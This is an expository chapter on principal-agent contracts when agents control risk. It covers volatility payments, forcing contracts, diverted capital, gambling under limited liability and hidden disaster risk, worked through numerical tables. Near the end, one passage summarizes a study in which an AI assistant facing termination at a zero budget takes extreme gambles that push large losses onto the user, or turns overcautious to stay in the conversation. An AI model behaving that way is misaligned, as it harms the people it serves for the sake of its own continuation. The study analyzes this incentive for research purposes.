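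Holmström and Milgrom's formula also gives a share of 1 when α is zero. The example therefore doesn't support giving a full share to an agent that dislikes risk in its final wealth. For such an agent, with α = 0.01, k = 1 and σ = 100, the formula gives a share of only about 0.01.

If the principal in the example may use only smooth pay, it can get as close as it likes to the same profit but never reach it, so no best contract exists.

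## Contracts when the agent controls the volatility

In the continuous-time contracts described so far, the agent's effort changes average output, but the agent cannot control volatility. However, an agent that chooses methods, suppliers or investments also chooses how much its output fluctuates.

In 1995, Sung analyzed an early model in which the agent chooses the volatility and the principal sees output only once, at the end. The principal therefore cannot tell whether output was steady or volatile along the way. As Cvitanić and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work, the best contract in this model is still linear in final output. A principal that watches output continuously can instead measure the volatility and pay for it directly.

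### What a continuous record of output reveals

Suppose output has an average growth rate a and a volatility σ. The principal divides one unit of time into n equal steps, squares the change in output over each step and adds up the squares. The sum is σ² + a²/n on average, with a standard error of about σ² × √(2/n), which is about 1% of σ² for 20,000 steps. As the steps shrink, the sum converges to σ², the quadratic variation of output.

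*Dynamic Asset Allocation with Hidden Volatility* (Feng and Westerfield, 2017) shows the same thing with algebra. If output rises from 10 to 13, its square rises by 69. Subtracting twice the starting value times the change, which is 60, leaves 9, the square of the change. The principal can do this calculation at every moment, whatever the agent did to produce the output.

More frequent observation doesn't help the principal estimate the average growth rate, because the estimate depends only on the total change over the period. With a = 50 and σ = 100, the estimate after one unit of time has a standard error of 100, twice the growth rate itself, however often the principal looks. Effort therefore stays hidden in continuous time, although the principal can observe total volatility.

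If output has only one source of risk, the agent therefore cannot hide its risk-taking. With several sources, the principal learns only the total risk, as with the portfolio of two independent assets described earlier. Suppose each asset has a volatility of 1, and the first earns 0.4 on average per unit held while the second earns 1. Holding 3 units of the first and 4 of the second gives a quadratic variation of 25 per unit of time, and so does holding 5 units of the first alone. The mixed portfolio earns 5.2 on average, while the other earns 2.

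A manager can control volatility even when the workers do not. Hubert studies a firm whose owner sees only net profit, which is the workers' output minus their pay. The workers control only their average output, but the manager decides how their pay varies with what they produce. If a worker's output has a volatility of 100 and the worker keeps a 30% share, the volatility left in net profit is 70. With a 50% share, it is 50. Sung (2015) had restricted the manager to a linear contract in a one-period model and described this restriction as harmless. Hubert shows that in continuous time the owner can do better by also linking the manager's pay to the quadratic variation of net profit, and sees this as an argument for paying managers in stock options.

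### A share, a payment for risk and a steering coefficient

Cvitanić and colleagues derive a contract of this kind for a CARA agent that receives its pay at the end. With a single source of risk and constant terms, it is

pay = w₀ + b × (change in output) + ½(αb² + Γ) × (quadratic variation) − G × (length of the contract)

Each part has its own job:

- **w₀** is a fixed sum, which the principal sets just high enough for the agent to accept the contract.
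- **b** is the agent's share of output.
- **½αb²** per unit of quadratic variation is the exact risk premium for that share.
- **½Γ** per unit of quadratic variation is an extra payment, or a deduction if Γ is negative, that steers the agent towards more or less risk.
- **G** is a charge equal to the most the agent could gain, per unit of time, from the other terms.

To see what Γ does, suppose each unit of volatility adds m to average output and costs the agent c(σ). The ½αb² payment cancels the agent's dislike of risk, so the agent chooses σ to maximize

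bmσ + ½Γσ² − c(σ)

and G is the maximum of this expression. The coefficient α has dropped out. With Γ at zero the agent acts as a risk-neutral agent with the same share and the same costs would act. A positive Γ makes it behave as if it liked risk, and a negative Γ restores some of its caution.

The next table again uses an agent with α = 0.01 and a half share. Volatility starts at 100, changing it to σ costs ½ × 0.001 × (σ − 100)², and risk does not raise average output.

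| Γ | Payment per unit of quadratic variation | Chosen σ | Total payment for variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.009 | −$0.00325 | 10 | −$0.33 |
| −0.0025 | $0 | 29 | $0 |
| 0 | $0.00125 | 100 | $12.50 |
| 0.0005 | $0.0015 | 200 | $60 |
| 0.0009 | $0.0017 | 1,000 | $1,700 |

A plain share with no payment for variation corresponds to the second row, so it also has a Γ, equal to −αb². To reduce volatility further, the principal has to fine the agent for variation.

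In the fourth row, the agent receives $60 for variation. Bearing the risk costs it $50 and raising the volatility costs it $5, and the charge G takes back the remaining $5. A principal that knows the agent's preferences and costs can therefore get the agent to take more risk without overpaying. A principal that overestimates α accidentally offers a positive Γ, as with the overly generous variance payment in the one-stage case, and does not impose the charge that should go with it.

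The calculation fails if changing the volatility costs nothing and the agent can raise it without limit. The agent then maximizes bmσ + ½Γσ². If Γ is positive, the second term eventually outgrows the first even when m is negative, so for any level of risk, the agent prefers some higher level. G would have to be infinite, and the principal cannot write the contract. The same happens at Γ = 0 if risk raises average output. The principal then needs a negative Γ, which leaves the agent bearing part of the cost of its risk, as partial compensation did in the one-stage case.

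### What the payment for variation is worth

Cvitanić and colleagues test the contract in an example where an investor hires a manager to run the two-asset portfolio. The investor's coefficient of risk aversion is 0.58 and the manager's is 10. The manager starts with 0.5 units of the first asset, and moving away from the starting holdings costs the manager ½ × 0.4 × (change)² for the first asset and ½ × (change)² for the second. The investor sees the portfolio's value but not its holdings.

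They plot how much the investor loses by offering the best plain share instead of the best contract with a payment for variation, as the manager's starting holding of the second asset changes. Solving their equations at five points gives these figures, where the investor's gain is its certainty equivalent per unit of time after paying the manager:

| Starting units of second asset | Payment per unit of variation | Exact risk premium | Investor's gain | Gain with a plain share |
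|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 2 | About 0 | 0.015 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.016 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.015 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

Leaving out the payment costs the investor about 14% of its gain in the first row, 5% in the second and 10% in the fourth. In the last row it turns a gain into a loss. With 2 units, the portfolio is already close to what the investor wants, so the payment is worth almost nothing.

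A bigger share would give the manager more reason to buy the second asset, but the manager dislikes risk so much that the investor would have to pay heavily for the extra exposure. Paying for variation instead lets the investor keep the share in the second row at about 6%.

In that row the investor pays almost four times the exact risk premium. In the earlier examples this would be a gross overpayment, but here it is the best contract. It is safe because each further shift in the portfolio costs the manager more, so the extra payment changes the holdings by a limited amount. Γ is about 0.1, and the manager would want unlimited risk only if it exceeded 0.4. Cvitanić and colleagues contrast such a reward with the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of fund performance that divides average excess return by volatility and so penalizes volatility. Their investor wants to penalize volatility only when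 the manager starts with too much of it.

The payment only partly makes up for what the investor cannot see. If the investor could choose the holdings directly, its gain would be 0.46 in the first row instead of 0.26. Paying for total variation also encourages the manager to invest heavily in the first asset, which is easier to move but earns less.

### Dictating the volatility

Since the principal can measure total volatility, it could tell the agent what the volatility should be at each moment and punish any departure. Chiusolo and Hubert (2025) start from this idea in *A new approach to principal–agent problems with volatility control*. In their alternative problem, the principal chooses both the pay and the path of quadratic variation, and the agent may choose only actions that produce that path.

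The principal cannot do worse here than in the original problem, because it now chooses the volatility too. The problem is also easier to solve. Once the volatility is fixed, the agent influences only average output, so the methods for models with fixed volatility apply. Chiusolo and Hubert then show that a contract with a suitable Γ gives the principal the same result even when it cannot dictate the volatility, because the steering payment leads the agent to choose the volatility the principal would have ordered. Since the principal could not have done better by giving orders, this contract must be the best one.

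*Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems*, by Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2017), had already reached the same conclusion with a much harder proof. They describe a contract by how sensitive the agent's value is to output and to quadratic variation, and argue that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts of this form. Through the simpler proof, Chiusolo and Hubert found that both proofs need an additional assumption, and they gave an example in which it fails and no choice of Γ is good enough.

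Chiusolo, Hubert and colleagues (2026), including Cvitanić's two co-authors, Possamaï and Touzi, explain when this happens and show how to fix it in *Forcing and duality-corrected contracts for volatility control*. Let S be the variance per unit of time, and let N(S) be the most the agent can gain, before any payment for variation, if it has to produce exactly S. A contract with coefficient Γ adds ½ΓS, so the agent chooses the S that maximizes N(S) + ½ΓS. If N curves downward, the principal can set Γ so that the agent chooses whatever S the principal wants, but if N curves upward, the agent chooses either the lowest or the highest possible S, whatever Γ is.

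In their example, the agent is risk-neutral, S can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and keeping output steady is costly for the agent. Its cost is 1 − S², so N(S) = S² − 1. The principal bears a cost of S³. The two costs add up to 1 at S = 0 and at S = 1, but only to 23/27, or about 0.85, at S = 2/3, which is therefore the best level. The closest the principal can come with Γ alone is to set it at −2:

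| S | N(S) | With Γ = −2 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2/3 | −0.56 | −1.22 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under the uncorrected contract, the agent chooses one of the extremes, S = 0 or S = 1, and the total cost is 1. The correction adds S − S², which is 0.22 at S = 2/3 and zero at the extremes. Chiusolo and colleagues interpret this amount as compensation for being unable to randomize. An agent that could mix the extremes, choosing S = 1 two-thirds of the time, would produce the same average variance as at S = 2/3 with a gain of −0.33 instead of −0.56, and the corrected contract pays the difference.

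One weakness of the corrected contract is that it leaves this agent indifferent between all levels of S. The principal gets S = 2/3 only if the agent, when indifferent, does what the principal prefers. The other contract they propose, a forcing contract, doesn't depend on such goodwill. It pays

w₀ + b × (change in output) − N(S) × time − penalty × (S − target)² × time

Subtracting N(S) cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from choosing one variance over another. Only the penalty still depends on that choice, so the agent chooses the target variance and never pays the penalty. This works whichever way N curves, as long as the agent can produce the target variance.

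Chiusolo and colleagues check several published applications, including the two-asset portfolio, a model of investment in green bonds and a model that rewards households for using electricity more steadily. N curves downward in all of them, so their contracts need no correction. But a correction is needed in a fairly ordinary case they also describe, where the agent's cost is proportional to volatility. The cost is then proportional to the square root of the variance, so each extra unit of variance costs less than the one before. Raising the variance from 4 to 9, for example, costs only as much as raising it from 1 to 4. As the payment for variation rises, the agent jumps from too little risk to too much.

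A forcing contract also does less damage when the principal misjudges the agent's risk aversion. Chiusolo and colleagues assume that the principal knows the agent's preferences, but their contract is easy to test with a wrong guess. Take a CARA agent with α = 0.01, a half share and free choice of σ. The principal wants σ = 200, a variance of 40,000, and mistakenly pays the risk premium of an agent with A = 0.012. With no penalty, the agent would want unlimited risk. Add a penalty of a millionth of a dollar times the squared gap from the target variance, and the agent chooses

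S = target + (A − α)b² / (4 × penalty rate) = 40,000 + 125

which is a volatility of 200.3. The penalty grows with the square of the variance, and the overpayment only in proportion to it, so the penalty always wins in the end.

This protection depends on good measurement. If the principal estimates the variance from 200 observations, even an obedient agent will appear to miss the target and pay an average penalty of about $16. With ten observations the average is about $320, over six times the $50 risk premium, and the principal has to compensate the agent for the penalty as well as the risk. A small penalty rate reduces this cost, but it also means that a mistaken payment can lead the agent to choose a variance further from the target.

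### Risk that hides misused capital

Even if the principal controls total volatility perfectly, the agent can still choose where the volatility comes from. Feng and Westerfield study an agent that uses this freedom to hide that it is diverting capital. The principal supplies capital K, and the agent is supposed to invest all of it in projects with volatility σ. Cash flow then has a mean of f(K)μ(σ) and a total volatility of f(K)σ. The function f rises ever more slowly because good projects run out, and μ rises with σ up to a point and then falls. Each unit of capital that the agent diverts to uses it enjoys is worth λ to the agent and earns the principal nothing.

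The principal can see total volatility and requires a certain level of it, so an agent that invests less capital must make up the missing volatility with riskier projects. The values Feng and Westerfield use include f(K) = 2√K, μ(σ) = ⅓√σ − 0.37σ and λ = 0.02. With these values, total volatility is 0.4 when K = 4 and σ = 0.1. If the agent invests only 1 unit and raises σ to 0.2, total volatility is still 0.4, so the principal doesn't notice the change. Average cash flow falls from 0.274 to 0.150, and the agent gets private benefits of 0.06.

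The remedy is to give the agent a large enough share of the cash flow. A share of 49% would deter this particular diversion, but smaller ones would still pay. To rule out all of them, the share must be at least

b = λ / (f′(K) × (μ(σ) − σμ′(σ)))

which is 76% in this case. The required share falls as σ rises. When projects are already risky, a further increase in risk adds less to the average return or even lowers it, so diverting capital and covering it up costs the agent more.

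Both sides are risk-neutral in this model, so the principal owes no risk premium. Volatility is still costly. Swings in cash flow move the agent's continuation value in proportion to the agent's share, and if that value falls to its lower limit, the principal has to dismiss the agent or stop the project for a while, both of which are expensive. After poor results, the principal therefore wants to reduce the agent's exposure, which equals the agent's share times total volatility.

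Whether that calls for safer or riskier projects depends on how fast the required share falls as σ rises. The table compares two of the return functions Feng and Westerfield use, with K = 4:

| Average return μ(σ) | σ | Share required | Total volatility | Agent's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓√σ − 0.37σ | 0.15 | 62% | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| ⅓√σ − 0.37σ | 0.20 | 54% | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| σ − 3σ² | 0.15 | 59% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
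| σ − 3σ² | 0.20 | 33% | 0.8 | 0.27 |

With the first return function, safer projects reduce the agent's exposure, so the principal chooses too little risk, setting σ below the 0.203 that maximizes the average return. With the second function, riskier projects reduce the exposure because they allow a much smaller share, so the principal chooses too much risk, setting σ above the ideal level of 0.167.

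The general condition concerns the ratio

h(σ) = σ / (μ(σ) − σμ′(σ))

which is proportional to the agent's exposure at a given amount of capital. If h rises with σ, projects are too safe. If h falls with σ, they are too risky. In other words, the contract leads to too much risk when a 10% increase in σ lets the principal cut the agent's share by more than about 10%.

This excess risk is modest compared with the unlimited risk that an overly generous variance payment can cause. The principal chooses it knowingly and never accepts projects with a negative average return, so with the second function σ must stay below 0.333, twice the ideal level. The principal also gives the agent less capital after poor results, and total volatility is below its ideal level even when each project is too risky. After enough good results, the agent's share reaches λ/r, where r is the principal's cost of capital,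 and both capital and risk are at their ideal levels.

Feng and Westerfield show that the principal can produce all this by charging for capital. The agent can take as much capital as it likes at a hurdle rate, which is deducted from the cash flow before the two sides divide it. At the intended share b and the intended volatility, the rate is λ/b. If λ is 2% and the principal's own cost of capital is 3%, an agent with a two-thirds share pays 3%, and one with a 50% share pays 4%. An agent that asks for a larger share than intended pays a surcharge, as does one that asks for more total volatility when projects are on the safe side. When projects are too risky, the principal instead gives a discount for extra volatility, because the agent would otherwise avoid risks that lower the average return.

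Companies set hurdle rates well above their cost of capital. Feng and Westerfield cite a survey by Jagannathan and colleagues in which the hurdle rate averaged 15% and the cost of capital 8%. Feng and Westerfield's model gives one possible reason for the gap. It predicts that the gap should shrink after a manager does well and widen after failures, which could distinguish it from other explanations. They consider the case with too much risk unusual for ordinary companies, though they note that some finance chiefs have told researchers they might lower the hurdle rate to encourage managers to make risky investments.

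The model may also help explain why studies disagree on whether managers with larger shares take less risk. At any moment, raising the share makes the agent choose safer projects. Over time, though, a run of good results raises both the share and, with the first return function, the riskiness of the projects. A researcher who follows one firm through good and bad years could therefore find that larger shares go with more risk.

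## Agents with little left to lose

An agent whose pay has a floor may gamble even if nobody pays it for variability, because it shares in the project's gains but not in losses below the floor. An agent with a lot to lose has reason to be careful, but after bad results it may have little left to lose.

### Gambling below the floor

Suppose a principal promises an agent 10% of the amount by which a project's final value exceeds $100. With one stage left, the project is worth $80. The safe choice would bring it to $85. A gamble would bring it to $150 with a probability of 20% and to $20 otherwise.

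| Choice | Average final value | Agent's average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | $85 | $0 | $85 |
| Gamble | $46 | $1 | $45 |

The gamble lowers the average value by $39. The agent gains $1, so the principal loses $40.

Risk aversion doesn't stop this agent from gambling. The safe course is certain to pay it nothing, while the gamble pays $5 or nothing, so any agent that prefers more money to less will gamble. At α = 0.01, the gamble is worth 98 cents to the agent, almost as much as its average payoff. The size of the possible loss doesn't affect the choice either, so the agent would still gamble if failure left the principal $1,000 in debt.

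The agent's choice depends on how well the project is going. If the safe course ended at $125, the agent would be sure of $2.50 and refuse the gamble. A risk-neutral agent gambles only when the safe course would end below $110. If the agent also had to pay 10% of any shortfall below $100, it would play safe even at $80, because it would lose $1.50 by playing safe and $5.40 on average by gambling.

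### Stage payments that the agent keeps

Paying by the stage makes the agent more careful only if the gamble puts the payment at risk. The table adds a stage payment of $2 to the first example, under different conditions:

| Stage payment | Agent's average pay, safe course | Agent's average pay, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 |
| $2 for earlier stages, already paid | $2 | $3 |
| $2 for this stage, paid before any loss shows | $2 | $3 |
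| $2 for this stage, paid only if the project doesn't lose value | $2 | $1.40 |
| $2 for a later stage, which goes ahead only if this one doesn't lose value | $2 | $1.40 |

Pay affects the agent's decision only if the agent can still lose it, because money that the agent keeps after a later failure adds the same amount to both choices. Here the agent has an 80% chance of losing that pay if it gambles, so it plays safe if it has more than $1.25 at stake. The principal can therefore prevent a $40 loss by paying slightly more than $1.25, as long as it pays only after it can see whether the project has lost value.

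Some stage payments make gambling more attractive. Suppose the principal pays the agent 10% of every increase in value and takes nothing back after a decrease. A project that gains $5 in each of ten stages earns the agent $5 in total. A project that alternately rises and falls by $50 over the same ten stages ends where it started but earns the agent $25, so the principal is in effect paying for variance without meaning to.

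The size of the gamble the agent wants depends on what it gains by surviving. Dybvig and Hou's *Gambling for Redemption or Ripoff, and the Impact of Superpriority* analyzes this choice for the owners of an indebted firm, who also have limited liability. Suppose the firm has $60 in cash and must repay $100 today to stay in business. The owners can bet the cash at fair odds, so a $60 bet that pays $200 succeeds 30% of the time.

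| Bet pays | Chance of success | Owners' average gain if the surviving business is worth $150 | If it is worth $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 60% | $90 | $30 |
| $200 | 30% | $75 | $45 |
| $6,000 | 1% | $60.50 | $59.50 |

If the business is worth more than the debt, the owners take the smallest bet that can save it. Dybvig and Hou call this gambling for redemption, and it also benefits the lenders. If the business is worth less than the debt, the owners lose by repaying, so they want a bet that fails as often as possible. *Gambling for Redemption or Ripoff* adds that owners can want such a bet even if the firm has enough cash to repay. An agent with little to gain from survival may therefore choose extreme risk, while one with more to gain takes only as much risk as it needs to survive.

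### Hidden disaster risk

Agents can also gamble in ways that look like good work. A trader who sells insurance against a financial crash collects steady premiums and looks successful until the crash comes. In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi (2014) find that even the best contract investors can offer sometimes permits such gambling.

In their one-stage version, the manager can secretly do two things. It can shirk or divert the proceeds of a success, which is worth λ to it, so its pay after a success must exceed its pay after an ordinary failure by at least λ. It can also gamble, which raises the chance of success by ρ but adds a chance δ of a disaster. Limited liability means that the worst the investors can do after a disaster is pay nothing. Gambling therefore gains the manager ρλ on average and costs it δ times its pay for an ordinary failure. To prevent gambling,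 the investors must pay at least

λρ/δ

for an ordinary failure.

Suppose a success brings in $1,000 and happens half the time without gambling, λ is $100, and gambling raises the chance of success by five percentage points. In each row below, gambling brings in an average of $50 from extra successes but loses an average of $200 to disasters, so it costs the firm $150 on average.

| Chance of disaster | Loss in a disaster | Pay needed after an ordinary failure | Extra average pay to prevent gambling |
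|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $50 | $45 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $500 | $495 |
| 0.1% | $200,000 | $5,000 | $4,995 |

When the disaster is rarer, the manager worries less about losing its pay, so it must have more to lose before it will avoid gambling. In the first row, the investors spend $45 to avoid a $150 loss. In the other rows, prevention costs more than gambling, so the investors either let the manager gamble or don't start the project.

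Investors can deter gambling much more cheaply if everyone can see when a disaster strikes and only gamblers suffer from it. DeMarzo and colleagues give the example of an earthquake. If a building survives one, its builder probably didn't cut corners. The investors can pay nothing for an ordinary failure and a bonus of λρ/δ for surviving a disaster. In the second row, the bonus is $500, but it is due only 1% of the time, so it costs $5 on average. The manager's total pay averages $55, the same as if the investors let it gamble.

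Oil spills don't provide the same test, since a company without a spill may just have been lucky. For banks, DeMarzo and colleagues suggest giving managers put options, which pay out when a share price collapses, on other companies that a crisis would ruin. Managers could collect only if their own company was still in good shape. They note that the options might tempt managers to bring down competitors.

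In the dynamic version, the manager fears disaster because it would lose its continuation value, which is everything it still expects from the contract. Gambling adds ρ a year to cash flow, of which the manager can take a fraction λ, but it also brings a yearly chance δ of disaster. The manager gambles if its continuation value is below λρ/δ. In the numerical example, λ is 1, ρ is 2 and δ is 5%, so the threshold is 40. A manager with a continuation value of 50 expects to gain 2 a year by gambling and lose 2.5, so it does not gamble. At 20, it expects to lose only 1, so it gambles.

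The investors could stop a manager with a continuation value of 30 from gambling by promising it another 10, but if they made up for its losses this way, it could steal without consequences. This manager can keep every dollar it diverts, so each dollar of missing cash flow has to reduce its future pay by a dollar. The investors would rather it didn't gamble, but while it does, they must also let the amount they owe it grow by 17% a year instead of 12%, to compensate it for the 5% chance of losing everything.

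A bonus for surviving a disaster also helps in the dynamic version. A manager with a continuation value of 30 needs a bonus of 10 to reach the threshold. But DeMarzo and colleagues find that gambling is still optimal when the continuation value is low enough. The likely reason, based on their equations, is that the required bonus would bring the manager closer to dismissal. At 10, the bonus would have to be 30, which adds 1.5 a year to what the manager expects. The investors owe it growth of only 1.2 a year, so the rest of its continuation value must shrink.

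Another remedy is to weaken the reward for good results. If the manager could keep only half of each diverted dollar, λ would be 0.5 and the threshold would fall from 40 to 20. The investors can't change the share the manager keeps, but if the hidden action is effort instead of theft, and each additional unit of effort is harder for the manager than the last, they can ask for less effort. *Risking Other People's Money* finds that the best contract then weakens incentives in order to limit risk-taking, and jumps back to strong incentives once it lets the manager gamble.

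### Shrinking the project or accepting the risk

Making the project smaller is another way to keep an agent careful after bad results. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies an agent that must work to prevent rare, large losses, such as industrial accidents. Both sides are risk-neutral. The losses far exceed what the agent could pay, and they sometimes happen even when the agent is careful.

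An agent who neglects safety gains B per unit of project size and raises the rate of accidents by Δλ. To deter neglect, the agent must lose at least B/Δλ per unit of size after each accident. The best contract imposes exactly this minimum, because a larger penalty would bring the agent closer to the point where the principal has to shrink the project.

Suppose the agent runs ten plants and gains $10 a year per plant from neglecting them, which raises the firm's yearly accident rate by 0.05. To deter neglect, an accident must cost the agent $2,000 of its continuation value. If the agent had $4,500 before the accident, it still has $2,500, which is enough to deter further neglect. If it had $3,000, it has only $1,000 left and could not lose $2,000 in the next accident, so the principal closes five plants. Neglect is then worth only $50 a year in total, and the remaining $1,000 is enough to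 deter it.

The principal uses this remedy only as a last resort, since the plants are profitable. After any accident, it also stops paying the agent until enough time has passed without another. It expands the project only when the agent has enough at stake, because a larger project makes neglect more tempting.

*Dynamic Agency and Endogenous Risk-Taking* (Wong, 2019) reaches a different conclusion about project size. Wong's agent can secretly take risks that raise short-term profits but make large losses more likely. When the agent has too little at stake, the best contract encourages excessive risk, and shrinking the project to prevent it is not optimal. Biais and colleagues mainly look for the best contract that always prevents avoidable risk, whereas Wong lets the principal tolerate the risk when preventing it costs too much.

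Wong's principal can remove the risk by accepting low effort if low effort doesn't harm the project too much and the agent gains little from shirking. Wong also warns against hedging all of the firm's downside risk, because this encourages the agent to gamble. In the first example, an agent whose safe course ends at $125 is sure of $2.50 and refuses the gamble. If insurance made up any fall below $125, the gamble would pay the agent $5 one time in five and $2.50 otherwise, or $3 on average, so the agent would take it.

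The principal might also pay the agent to leave. In *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents*, Possamaï and Rossato (2024) study a risk-averse agent who works both to make the project grow and to make accidents less likely. If the agent is more impatient than the principal and accidents are expensive, the principal may prefer to end the contract with a lump sum when the agent's continuation value is low, and to retire the agent on a pension when it is higher. If accidents are cheap, the principal never ends the contract with a lump sum. These results compare ways of parting with the agent, and Possamaï and Rossato could not establish whether parting is ever optimal when effort is hidden.

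### When the project has little left to lose

In most of these models, the principal would forbid the risk if it could do so for free. But *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) describes projects in which the principal wants the agent to take risks early and stop later.

The project is complete when progress reaches a target. The agent's hidden effort moves progress forward on average, and random shocks move it in both directions. The principal receives a lump sum on completion but can abandon the project at any time for a smaller salvage value. The agent has CARA preferences and can secretly save and borrow, and its pay has no lower limit. Poor results therefore don't make the agent harder to motivate. The best contract depends only on how far the project has come.

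In the model without risk-taking, the contract pays the agent a fraction 1/(1 + αkσ²) of the value that each extra unit of progress adds for the principal. This is the share in Holmström's formula. Extra progress is worth more near the target, so the agent's pay per unit and effort both rise as the project advances.

Bonatti and colleagues solve one special case exactly. The table uses this case with α = 0.01, k = 1, σ = 10, an interest rate of 10%, a completed project worth $190 and a salvage value of $100. Suppose the agent has one brief chance to use a risky method that adds progress at a rate of one unit a year but raises the yearly rate of breakdowns from 10% to 20%. A breakdown ends the project and leaves only the salvage value. The last two columns show what the risky method adds and what it costs, at yearly rates.

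| Units still to go | Project value | Agent's effort | Gain from faster progress | Expected loss from extra breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (abandoned) | $100 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $110 | 1 | $2 | $1 |
| 10 | $140 | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| 5 | $162.50 | 2.5 | $5 | $6.25 |
| Just before completion | $190 | 3 | $6 | $9 |

With 20 units to go, a breakdown costs the principal only $10, because the project is worth little more than its salvage value. The risky method is worth using at that point. Near completion, a breakdown costs almost $90, and the risky method's faster progress doesn't make up for it. A principal who could see the agent's method would have the agent switch to the safe one with 10 units to go.

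If the principal can't see which method the agent uses, it has to make the safe one attractive. The agent earns more when progress is faster, so it prefers the risky method unless it loses money in a breakdown. With 10 units to go, its pay rises by $2 for each unit of progress, so the risky method earns it an extra $2 a year. That method also adds 0.1 to the yearly rate of breakdowns. A risk-neutral agent would need to face a $20 fine for a breakdown to choose the safe method. This agent dislikes large losses more than a risk-neutral one would, so a fine of about $18 is enough.

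Breakdowns also happen under the safe method, so a principal that fines the agent for them must also pay it a risk premium. This gives the principal another reason to allow risk. With 10 units to go, a principal that can see which method the agent uses is indifferent between the safe and risky methods, while one that cannot prefers to let the agent take the risk.

The best contract sets a cutoff level of progress. Below it, the agent uses the risky method. The principal doesn't punish breakdowns there, and doesn't need to reward them because the agent's pay for progress already makes the risky method attractive. Above the cutoff, the agent uses the safe method, and the principal fines it for a breakdown. The fine rises as the project nears completion because the agent's pay per unit of progress also rises. Bonatti and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when the risky method raises the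 breakdown rate enough or progress is volatile enough. If completion is valuable enough, the agent switches to the safe method before the project ends.

Effort rises up to the cutoff, drops abruptly there and then rises again, and it may peak before the end. It drops because more effort requires more pay for progress, which makes the risky method more tempting and so requires a larger fine. In the example with 10 units to go, forbidding the risky method lowers the best level of effort from 2 to about 1.9. If the principal could see what the agent does, effort would rise throughout.

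As one example, Bonatti and colleagues describe a drug company that may rush a compound into clinical trials to save time, accepting a higher risk that regulators reject it. They cite an estimate that only 7.9% of drugs entering the first phase of trials between 2011 and 2020 would win approval.

Volatility can also help the principal when the project is going badly, because the principal can limit its losses by abandoning the project. With 20 units to go, the project in the table is worth $110. If progress were equally likely to jump 10 units forward or 10 back, the project would be worth $140 or $100, an average of $120. But volatility also makes it more expensive to motivate the agent, so a more volatile project isn't always better.

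The lack of a lower limit on the agent's pay matters a great deal here. In the version without breakdowns, the principal can pay the agent continuously or settle everything at the end, and the agent works equally hard either way. Letting the agent keep stage payments does no harm, because its pay falls after bad results as much as it rises after good ones. If the principal settles at the end, the agent may even owe the principal money. An agent that couldn't pay an $18 fine would need at least $18 of future pay to lose, as in the model of DeMarzo and colleagues.

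### Risk-taking after losses in practice

In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Coval and Shumway (2005) compared the risk that proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade took in the afternoon with their results that morning. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. They also bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those that had prevailed before.

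Coval and Shumway attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The traders took more risk to recover what they had lost. So when an agent takes more risk after losses, the principal can't be sure that a floor under pay is the cause, and removing the floor might not stop the risk-taking.

The same incentives can arise for AI systems that have to stop when they run out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) analyzes an agent that tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of steps. Rewards add to its budget and losses reduce it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and bears no loss beyond that point, but the person it works for may have to.

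In their example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10, which stands for a user's remaining patience. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant has one more answer to give:

| Answer | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
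| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer because it can lose at most 10, while the user bears the full loss of 100. If its budget were above 50, it would choose the moderate answer, as the user would want.

If the conversation continues, the assistant also has a reason to be careful, because it would lose all later rewards if it ran out of budget. Suppose the rest of the conversation is worth V to the assistant, whatever its budget, if it survives this answer. Asking for more detail is then worth 1 + V, and the extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95V. Once V exceeds 160, the assistant prefers to ask for more detail, even though the user would get more from a moderate answer now. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the threat of termination can make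 an agent either too bold or too cautious, depending on its budget and how many steps remain.

The agents are idealized planners in a mathematical model and numerical examples. They have no built-in preference for or against risk, and the stopping rule produces both their risk-seeking and their risk-avoiding behavior. The results show what such a rule rewards, but they don't measure how often deployed AI systems respond to it.

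## Pay schedules that remove the reward for gambling

In the previous section's failing project, the agent earned 10% of any value above $100 and lost nothing if the value ended below that. Such pay is convex, meaning each extra dollar of value earns the agent at least as much as the one before.

Executive stock options have the same shape. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed strike price, so it pays the difference if the share price ends above the strike price and nothing if it ends below. Whether options make an executive take more risk depends on how many the executive holds and how much that executive dislikes risk.

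### Why options can make an agent more cautious

Suppose an executive can keep the share price at a sure $120 or gamble on $160 or $80 with equal odds. An option with a strike price of $100 pays $20 in the first case, and $60 or nothing in the second. With α at 0.01, the choice depends on the number of options:

| Options held | Pay if safe | Pay if the gamble succeeds | Worth of the gamble to the executive | Choice |
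|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $60 | $25.57 | Gamble |
| 2 | $40 | $120 | $42.99 | Gamble |
| 3 | $60 | $180 | $54.02 | Safe |
| 5 | $100 | $300 | $64.46 | Safe |

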